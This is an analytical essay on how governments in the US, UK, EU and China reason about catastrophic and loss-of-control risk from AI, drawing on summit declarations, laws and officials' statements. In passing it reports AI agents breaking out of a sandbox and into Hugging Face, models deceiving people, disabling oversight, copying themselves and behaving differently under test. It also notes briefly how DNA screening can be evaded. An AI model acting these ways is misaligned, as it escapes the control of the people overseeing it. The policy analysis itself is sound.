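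A better reply is that many decisions don't need an exact p. Sunak's government had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. Suppose Britain would spend £1 million to save a life and counts only its own 69 million people. The taskforce is then worth the money if p × r is above one in 690,000. Someone who thinks p is anywhere between one in 100 and one in 10,000 can support the taskforce without choosing a figure, if they expect it to remove at least 1.5% of the risk. The objection that the probabilities are guesses still holds against expensive measures such as a long halt, because the table shows that whether a halt is worthwhile changes within the range over which experts disagree.

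Officials say far less about r than about p, although the two matter equally. r can be negative, because a badly designed measure can make a disaster more likely.

### Insurance against a rare loss

In FedScoop's *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech and the risks*, from early 2024, Beyer called it "really irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about existential risk from AI. He did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously", and likened them to people who dismiss climate change or never think about nuclear weapons. ARLnow's *Bias, deepfakes and "Skynet"-style risks are among Beyer's AI priorities* reported that, at a business summit that year, he described his small role on the House's 24-member AI task force as making sure the others didn't forget existential risks.

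Beyer asked for modest measures, telling the same summit that the task force wanted a "very light touch" and that none of its 14 bills was specifically regulatory. An expected loss of 8.2 million lives would justify much more. He may have meant one in 1,000 as a figure of speech, doubted that regulation would remove much of the risk, or asked only for what he thought Congress would pass; his statements fit any of these explanations.

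This reasoning resembles that of a household that pays a small insurance premium every year against a fire that will probably never happen. But an insurer pays after the fire, and nobody could collect after an extinction. Governments can only fund prevention, so unlike a homeowner choosing a policy, they need to know whether the prevention works.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, made a more cautious version of the argument a week before the Bletchley summit. He began with weapons, terrorism, fraud and cyber-attacks, and ended with loss of control over AI, which he said might happen in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He added that some experts thought it would never happen. But he said the consequences would be "incredibly serious" however unlikely it was, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of it.

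The last step relies on other people's judgement of p, the probability of the disaster. Some of those people are developers, who may be suspected of exaggerating the power of their products, and Sunak said in the same speech that they should not be "marking their own homework". It is consistent to take developers' warnings seriously while doubting their assurances of safety, because a company that says its product may be dangerous is usually speaking against its interest. This is less clear for AI than for most products, because a warning about a product's power can also advertise it.

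### Measures worth having even if the fear is wrong

The case for some measures hardly depends on how likely a disaster is, because they are useful in other ways. Dean Ball, whom the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes as the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, is sceptical of most proposals for governing AI. In early 2024, before he joined the White House, he thought AI was extremely unlikely to doom humanity, but he still wanted the federal government to know where the very largest AI data centres were and broadly what they did. In a September 2025 interview on the charity's podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, though rogue AI was still not his main worry.

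Ball told Wiblin that government is best placed to deal with "tail risks", meaning very improbable catastrophes, because markets, insurance and liability do not handle them efficiently. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from risking a disaster that would cause damage worth many times its assets.

Ball favoured precautions that impose little burden. Developers of open models could adopt practices that barely affect performance. Companies that make DNA to order could check who their customers are and screen the sequences for viruses, a policy he had worked on in government. He admitted that people could get round the screening. If it starts at 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), a buyer can order pieces of 49 from several suppliers and join them together. Intelligence agencies and disease surveillance would then have to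 catch what the screening missed.

Ball's colleagues in government talked of "a series of 95% solutions". If two checks each stop 95% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 400 gets past both. But the second check adds almost nothing if the same skill defeats both, so the benefit depends heavily on how different the checks are.

Disease surveillance and DNA screening are worth having even if the fears about AI are wrong, because surveillance would also detect a natural outbreak and screening would also hinder a terrorist who had never used AI. According to Wiblin's summary, Ball thinks many steps against catastrophe also make products more reliable and help with present harms, such as chatbots that assist teenagers' suicides. Precautions against loss of control have fewer such side benefits. One exception is testing whether agents try to break out of a locked environment,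 as OpenAI found in July 2026.

Ball also accepts that some risk will remain. He said the practical question in government was "what kind of risks are we just willing to silently tolerate". He thought that ensuring nobody could ever build a bioweapon with an open model would require massive intrusion into private life. Tolerating the remaining risk is reasonable for many hazards, but it is harder to accept for extinction. If the probability of extinction is one in 1,000, removing 95% of that risk still leaves an expected loss of 410,000 lives.

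### Measuring before deciding

Sunak instead took his uncertainty as a reason not to rush to regulate, asking how a government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He said Britain would build the ability to test models inside government, because at that point only the companies that made them were testing them. He announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme.

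In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan gave one reason why governments lacked knowledge of AI. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, radar, GPS and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could influence them, whereas private companies paid for AI. Buchanan said the closest the Biden administration came to regulating AI was requiring the top few laboratories to share their safety test results. Some chief executives told officials that this took one employee about a day. When a precaution takes so little work, almost any probability of disaster is enough to justify it.

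Waiting for test results is risky, however, if the disaster may come first. Suppose the probability of disaster, p, is either 1% or one in ten million, with even odds. A restriction would remove a tenth of the risk, but by delaying benefits it would do harm equivalent to losing 100,000 lives. It would save 8.2 million lives in expectation if p is 1%, which makes it clearly worthwhile, but only 82 if p is one in ten million, which makes it a mistake. A test that settled the question would let the government avoid that mistake, saving the equivalent of about 50,000 lives on average. But if the results came too late to act on, the government would lose the chance to save about 4 million lives on average. On these numbers, it should wait only if the chance of being too late is below about 1.2%.

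The numbers are invented, and different numbers would change the answer, but the example shows that "find out first" is a bet that there is time to find out. Sunak made that bet when he said loss of control was not something to lose sleep over "right now".

### Keeping a later choice open

Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, told Buchanan that people in government expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years, but became vague when he asked what to do about it. Buchanan asked for some "intellectual humility". He said it was consistent to conclude from the trend lines that very capable AI was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said the administration had founded the American AI Safety Institute and restricted sales of advanced chips to China so that its successors would have choices. He called the chip restrictions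 a "robustly good thing that we could do early" to gain time.

A reader in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an online discussion of the interview, found this unconvincing. The reader argued that anyone who believed what the laboratories were saying about superintelligence would want drastic action at once, and that a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 was reason enough. That goes too far, because a high probability doesn't help officials choose a measure if nobody knows which measures work, and any given measure may barely reduce the risk. But the reader was partly right. Uncertainty about what works is a reason to spend heavily on finding out, and the institutions Buchanan described were small and voluntary.

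Calling the chip controls "robustly good" is also a strong claim. They would be worth having on security grounds even if AGI were a long way off, and Buchanan hoped to use the resulting lead to work on safety and on coordination, possibly with China. Klein replied that choking off the central technology of the age was "pretty damn antagonistic" and might have made China a more intense competitor. If so, the controls gained time but also made that time more dangerous. Buchanan did not think that refusing to sell chips amounted to declaring a cold war, although he accepted that China might see it differently.

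Officials who leave a choice to their successors can't control what those successors decide. In May 2026, Beyer said in Practical AI's *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* that what mattered most to him was that Trump had saved the Safety Institute, under a new name and with many of the same staff. He also noted that Trump had decided to sell advanced Nvidia chips to China. That decision gave away part of the US lead in AI.

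Ball argues against regulation on the grounds that it closes off options. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", and that by writing rules before anyone understands the industry, we could "lock ourselves into some suboptimal dynamic". For example, he thinks rules meant to stop a rogue AI could make it hard to publish open models and so leave power with a handful of companies, which worries him more than a rogue AI does. He said he might be wrong about open models, and that this uncertainty was a reason to wait.

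Both sides appeal to flexibility, so it is useful to compare the mistakes each would make hard to undo. A legislature can repeal a law, though the people who gain from it will resist, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are on the internet. Buchanan's colleagues faced this problem in 2024 and decided that they did not yet have evidence to justify restricting open models, but that the government should keep watching. Ball's objection is persuasive against rules that would create new monopolies or permanent agencies. It is much weaker against a duty to report, and he seems to agree. He opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on AI safety, but supported SB 53 a year later, after "reasoning" models impressed him.

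### "I personally am not an AI doomer"

Three days before he left office in January 2025, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called two journalists to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that he also told them, "I personally am not an AI doomer". He believed that America could seize AI's opportunities, but that it had to "manage the downside risks" to do so.

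Other officials have used versions of the same disclaimer. Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" and said he did not want to be alarmist. Beyer told the Associated Press in 2024 that he tended to be an AI optimist and that no "robots with red eyes" were coming soon, then mentioned "deeper existential risks". Buchanan instead said he was no "AI evangelist", then said the risks were huge.

The disclaimer is useful to a speaker because it is vague. It can mean that disaster is unlikely, that AI development should not stop, or that the speaker doesn't belong to a group with an odd reputation. Sullivan could say it truthfully if he put the chance of disaster at 10%. It lets an official discuss how bad a disaster would be without giving, and having to defend, an estimate of how likely it is. An official who uses it also tells companies and investors that there is no plan to shut the companies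 down.

Each time an official disclaims being a "doomer", the label carries slightly more stigma, which makes it harder for a colleague who thinks disaster likely to say so. That colleague also has every reason to use the disclaimer, so it is poor evidence of what any official believes.

Sunak could not control how the press covered his speech. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought that "Dr Doom" would suit him at certain points in it. GB News capitalised "extinction" in the headline of *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, although the article reported his reassurances. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with his message that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over, then cited experts who thought he had dwelt too much on speculative catastrophes. Coverage of Beyer understated his concern instead.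 The Associated Press explained his "existential risks" as job losses, biased programs and deepfakes, although in other interviews that year he had plainly meant the end of humanity.

Sullivan explained his attention to bad outcomes by telling Axios, "I think about downside risk; that's my job." A fire chief likewise thinks about fires without believing that most houses will burn. On this view, governments should have someone who studies the bad outcomes while others look after growth. Sullivan was recounting a conversation with Andreessen, who had replied that a national security adviser should also care whether the world's AI applications ran on American technology or another country's. Sullivan thought that "a very fair point". It concerns the cost of precaution, and somebody has to weigh that cost against the possible harm.

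### Security, trust and present harm

Officials can also argue for many of the same measures without mentioning extinction. When reporters asked Sullivan in January 2025 to name the greatest threat to national security, he chose the speed at which AI would transform the world over China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). He warned Axios of lethal weapons in many more hands, lost jobs and misinformation. In an interview that August, which 80,000 Hours rebroadcast, he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into four kinds: security, economic, social and existential.

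Concern about national security probably shaped American policy more than fear of extinction did. Axios reported that members of Biden's senior staff said privately that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning. Axios did not name them and paraphrased what they said. But Klein described reaching AGI before China as Washington's controlling priority, and Buchanan, who had helped set that policy, did not dispute it.

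Some officials and technologists go further and argue that safety brings growth by earning public trust. Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had studied the early American railroads, which crashed so often that many people wouldn't ride them. Signals that warned of another train in the same section, better brakes and standard track widths changed that, and in his view made the rail system of the late 1800s possible. He was replying to Vice President Vance, who had argued for less caution about AI at a summit in Paris. Sunak promised that "safe AI" would attract jobs and investment. Jack Clark of Anthropic told a House committee in June 2025 that seat belts and airbags had enlarged the market for cars.

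If they are right, C is negative, and safety is worth having whatever p is. Klein's counterexample was nuclear power. Accidents, most of which killed few people, frightened the public so badly that governments imposed regulations that, in the industry's supporters' view, crippled it. The example partly supports Buchanan, since the accidents led to the regulation. At the June hearing another witness, Thomas Mahnken, warned that too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Clark that safety and speed were mostly not in conflict yet, but he expected trade-offs later.

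The trust argument works for harms that customers can see. Railway passengers learned from frequent crashes which lines to avoid, and the companies lost money until they improved. But no one would be left to learn from human extinction, and a product can be popular and reliable for years while the risk of a rare catastrophe grows. The argument therefore supports a good deal of ordinary safety work, but very little of the work aimed specifically at preventing a loss of control over AI.

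Kamala Harris, then Vice President, argued for a broader meaning of "existential" in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023 (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She said that people often use the phrase "existential threats" for AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioweapons. She then described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father in prison after a biased facial-recognition match, and a democracy flooded with false information. She concluded that governments should address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

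Harris's list of threats to humanity left out loss of control, and weapons that endanger millions are a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one. The larger change was to p, the probability of harm. For the harms she described to individuals, p is close to one because they are already happening, so nobody has to defend a guess. That is a strong case for acting on them, but they are still a different kind of problem from threats to humanity. A hospital safety-reporting programme, one of the measures she announced, helps patients but does nothing about a bioweapon. Testing models before release could help with both kinds of problem, and she announced an American AI Safety Institute in the same speech. She rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, but spent less time on choosing between protections, which a government with limited staff has to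 do.

### Beall's two races

Officials most often cite rivalry with China as their reason for not slowing down. In the formula, this is a claim about r, the share of the risk p that a rule removes. No American rule can remove a risk that Chinese developers create, so if American companies account for 70% of p, r cannot be above 0.7. It falls further if the work moves abroad or China speeds up, and it turns negative if the developer who takes the lead is more careless than the one who gave it up.

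Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who co-wrote Gladstone's report, argued that the rivalry with China was a reason for caution. He testified at the same House hearing as Clark, and the hearing's title included the words "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Beall said the United States was in two races with China, one for economic and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time and our own creation".

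1. The United States can win the first race and should try to.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.
3. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for every country, including the one that built it.
4. So the second race "cannot be won – only survived".
5. So the United States should compete hard in the first race and be open to a narrow deal with China on the second, if each side can verify it.

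Beall's testimony let a committee that had met to discuss China take loss of control seriously without softening its position on China, because he also asked for tighter protection of American technology, faster military adoption and deregulation. Not everyone accepted the third step of his argument. Representative Ritchie Torres told the hearing that "the first country to reach ASI", or artificial superintelligence, "will likely emerge as the superpower" of the century. Torres's conclusion follows if the winner can control what it builds and Beall's follows if it can't, but a member of Congress has no easy way to find out which is true.

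The two races are hard to separate in practice because they use the same chips, laboratories and models. Deregulation to win the first also speeds up the second, and Beall did not say where the boundary between them lies.

The objection about rivals is strong against a burdensome restriction that one country adopts alone. Beyer has accepted this, saying in the 2026 interview that a beautiful American regulatory system would not work in the long run if China had none, and that he wanted something like a new Geneva Convention. The objection is weak against testing, security and reporting, which slow development only slightly, and it doesn't apply to an agreement that binds both countries. Such an agreement depends on verification, and Beall's opening statement did not explain how either side would check on the other.

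## What governments outside the United States have put on paper

Beyer wanted something like a new Geneva Convention for AI. The closest governments have come is a series of declarations from four summits, the first held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The declarations are not binding, but officials negotiate them line by line, so when wording disappears between one summit and the next, it is usually because some government wanted it removed or none fought to keep it.

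### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union (EU) recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They said this harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction, although the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about it five months earlier.

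On the second day at Bletchley, ten of the countries and the EU met the AI companies to discuss testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not include China in its list of governments, so China agreed to the general warning but not to the practical follow-up.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where innovation and inclusivity joined safety as goals. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement, one of three texts in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They wrote of "severe" rather than "catastrophic" risks, but described those risks much more exactly. They wrote that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also described loss of control more clearly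 than any other text from the four summits, writing that a model might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join it either, while Mexico and New Zealand joined for the first time.

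The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government, sixteen companies, from China and the Middle East as well as the United States and Europe, said they would set their own thresholds for risks they considered unmanageable.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, does not mention the thresholds, catastrophe or loss of control. The signatories' priorities concerned jobs, energy use, market concentration and wider access to AI. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promised to keep addressing one danger, AI's threat to "information integrity".

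China signed the Paris summit statement, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. ThePrint noted that the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance had used the summit to argue for less caution. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity", and Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented this as a hint that Britain would now follow the United States towards unfettered innovation. But a government spokesperson had also objected that the statement did too little about national security, an objection an accelerationist would be unlikely to raise.

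India held the AI Impact Summit a year later, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026). The closest reference is the signatories' agreement that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration lists endorsements from 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN fund for farming. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

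| Summit | Catastrophe or loss of control in the text | Countries signing | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 (ministers) | "Severe" risks, including models that evade oversight | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | None | 58 | No | No | Yes |
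| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of signatories tripled as the texts mentioned disaster less. The host chooses the theme, and many of the countries that joined later have no frontier laboratory to worry about and good reason to want cheaper access to the technology. The change therefore may not mean that governments lost interest in the subject, although Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported a shift in the global agenda from safety to the spread and use of AI. The Paris text, like those before it, covered only civil uses and so left out military AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

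The debates at a summit may have little effect on its declaration. On 10 February 2026, more than a week before the New Delhi summit's closing days, officials in Brussels circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The governments endorsed that draft with only small grammatical corrections.

### The International AI Safety Report

Much of the material on severe risk had moved into a separate document, the scientific assessment of advanced AI that the governments at Bletchley had requested. Its second full edition came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think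 AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They describe loss of control as a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" and do not estimate its probability.

They do explain why experts disagree. Three conditions would have to hold:

1. AI systems become able to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown.
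2. They are inclined to use those abilities in harmful ways.
3. People deploy them where they have the access and permissions to do so.

The probability of losing control can be roughly estimated by multiplying the probabilities of the three steps, each given the ones before it. Someone who puts each step at 60% gets about 22%, close to Hinton's figure, while someone who puts each at 10% gets Beyer's figure of one in 1,000. A sixfold difference at each step becomes a 216-fold difference in the result, so people can reach very different estimates even if everyone is reasonable about each step.

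Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems did not meet the first condition. Agents lost track of long tasks, and researchers had seen deception and attempts to disable oversight only in rudimentary forms, mostly in laboratories. But the length of task that agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

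The evidence stops in December 2025, and some of it is now badly out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because people regained control fairly easily. But it is now much harder to dismiss the relevant behaviour as something models do only in contrived experiments, and do badly.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe what they call the "evidence dilemma" facing governments. Officials who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Sunak responded to this problem by promising to measure the risks first.

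The assessment is not an official position either. Its expert panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States. However, the panel gave only technical feedback, and the text does not necessarily represent any government's views, according to a disclaimer. The advisers range from Hinton and Russell to Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, and his co-author Kapoor was one of the writers. Because such a mixed group was bound to hedge, its agreement that loss of control merits serious study counts for more than another open letter from people who already agreed.

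Ministers did sign the forewords. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that "safety and security remain critical priorities". The declaration from the summit his government hosted that same month does not contain the word "safety".

### Britain renames its institute

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the first publicly backed body of its kind. Meyer (2025) recalls in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that its original concerns included chemical and biological weapons and humanity losing control of a superintelligence. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. The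 American institute changed its name later that year.

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle presented the new name as a better description of work on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also presented it as a way to raise public confidence so that people would use AI and the economy would grow. The announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services but did not mention loss of control.

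Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come not only from people who misuse AI but "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. Headlines saying Britain had dropped safety were therefore wrong about the most extreme risks. Kyle volunteered that paragraph to the committee that scrutinised him, which he would not have done if he had wanted the institute to stop thinking about uncontrolled AI.

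The institute did give up its work on bias and freedom of speech. Bias had been part of the brief that Sunak announced, so Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change" needs some qualification. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, provided it by saying the focus had been on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group close to the AI-ethics camp, was disappointed. He said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government seemed to be pivoting from safety to national security. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

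The renamed institute's later publications are better evidence of its priorities than anyone's statement about its name. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results the institute published in 2025 from tests of whether models could copy themselves to new computers. The models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at the other steps. Identity checks for cloud accounts, for example, still stopped them. These tests concern loss of control rather than fraud, so the institute kept working on loss of control while its brief lost some topics and gained others. Bengio and colleagues made a similar cut when they left bias, privacy and copyright out of the second edition of their report.

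The institute has no legal right to see a model and depends on companies for access. Labour promised to change that. Its 2024 manifesto offered "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to "place requirements" on them. A draft was due by the end of the year. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* found neither a bill nor a consultation some 20 months later, and SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) confirmed that the next programme, in May 2026, had no AI bill.

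On 12 October the UK government announced a further "suite of measures" on AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) highlighted changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents. Within about two weeks ministers had also added a clause to a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith (2026), who reported the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the discretion it would give ministers as very broad.

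If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have much of the power over models that Labour promised, without the bill. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory access to models and of any power to stop a dangerous one. The delay may be partly because ministers had not settled the law's purpose. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, judged that the institute kept Britain in touch with developers in the United States and China but was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

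### The European Union's systemic risk

The EU has passed a law, the AI Act, with separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act uses the phrase for large-scale harm, whereas Bengio and colleagues, who warn of the difference in a note, use it for diffuse effects such as job losses. Under the Act's definition, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market (through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society), and be able to spread at scale. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

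A company that provides such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Those duties do not name loss of control, but the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, list "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration uses exactly the same words. Courts and regulators use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own.

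The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The European position is therefore stronger than anything in the summit texts, although a company could still argue about what the Act itself requires.

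In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the Digital Omnibus. It delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025. Industry had lobbied against the high-risk rules on grounds of cost, which is a simpler explanation for the delay than a preoccupation with extinction, the distraction that AI-ethics critics complain of. The same amendment also addressed a present harm by banning apps that make fake nude pictures of people.

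The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, called for global rules in September 2026, shortly before Trump was due to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported the call alongside Trump's reply when a reporter asked whether he was concerned that AI might cause human extinction, "No, I don't have any." The Commission had a commercial motive as well as a safety one, because European companies already bear the cost of the AI Act and rules elsewhere would impose similar costs on their competitors.

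### China's official language

Chinese officials have written about control of AI since the summits began. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI always to remain under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that went much further. Its list of future risks includes an AI that acquires resources, replicates itself and tries to seize power from humans, a warning similar to MIRI's.

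Translation makes it hard to judge how much weight such language carries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the distinction Kyle drew when he renamed his institute does not exist in Chinese official documents. The same term covers a model that escapes human control, a data leak and a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. The 2024 framework is guidance, while China's binding rules for generative AI deal largely with the content models produce. This suggests that political control has so far mattered more to legislators than control of superintelligence.

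By the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump was calling for governments to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that this position contrasted even with Xi's. The contrast is real, but a state that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that would slow the leader, and Trump himself put the American lead at about a year. China's refusal to join the Seoul agreement, the most specific of the summit texts, is at least as informative as its speeches about cooperation. The agreement's description of models evading human oversight was very close to what China's own committee wrote four months later.

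### What a signature is worth

A government gives up nothing by signing a declaration and faces no penalty if it later ignores it. The Paris statement, for instance, omitted the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul and gave no explanation.

Signatures are also a poor guide to what governments believe about AI risk. Britain rejected the Paris text because it lacked practical clarity, then endorsed the New Delhi text, which is vaguer. The Trump administration also rejected the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi one within a year. Brookings thought the acceptance showed only that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. Both governments accepted a less demanding text without having announced a new view of the danger.

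The EU's record is the clearest evidence that the wording of summit statements is an unreliable guide to policy. The EU signed a statement in Paris that did not mention loss of control and another in New Delhi that did not mention risk. Between the two summits, EU law began requiring the companies that build the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risk.

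## How the US executive branch changed its position

The US government has reversed its position on AI twice, while the EU has mostly kept the AI law it passed. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, but by May 2026 his own White House was planning to examine new models before companies released them. Between those dates, an AI model proved extremely good at finding ways to hack software. Many of the same officials were in charge before and after the second reversal, so their record helps to show whether they came to share the fears they had mocked or made an exception for one kind of danger.

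### What Biden required

President Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Its text, in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers workers, privacy, discrimination and consumer protection as well as safety. The main duty it placed on AI developers was to report. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models disclose:

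- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it
- who held the models' weights, and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of their safety tests.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large, general models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. For example, a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Until the department settled on a technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself.

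Loss of control was therefore part of a presidential order that bound companies, but only as one clause in a definition. A company that reported alarming results could still release its model, and the order did not require the government to test models before release. Axios corrected one of its stories on this last point in 2026. Biden was stricter about synthetic DNA, which he wanted federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. Dean Ball later worked on the same precaution under Trump.

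Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed another order directing senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). Trump could end the reporting duty without anyone's agreement because Congress had never put it into a statute.

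### "Hand-wringing about safety"

Vice President Vance explained the new policy at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (transcript in The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The AI future, he said, was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). In a caveat that received less attention, he said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

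Vance gave two main reasons for his position. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He also suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted to hold back their competitors. A person could accept both reasons and still think AI very dangerous, because neither depends on how likely a disaster is.

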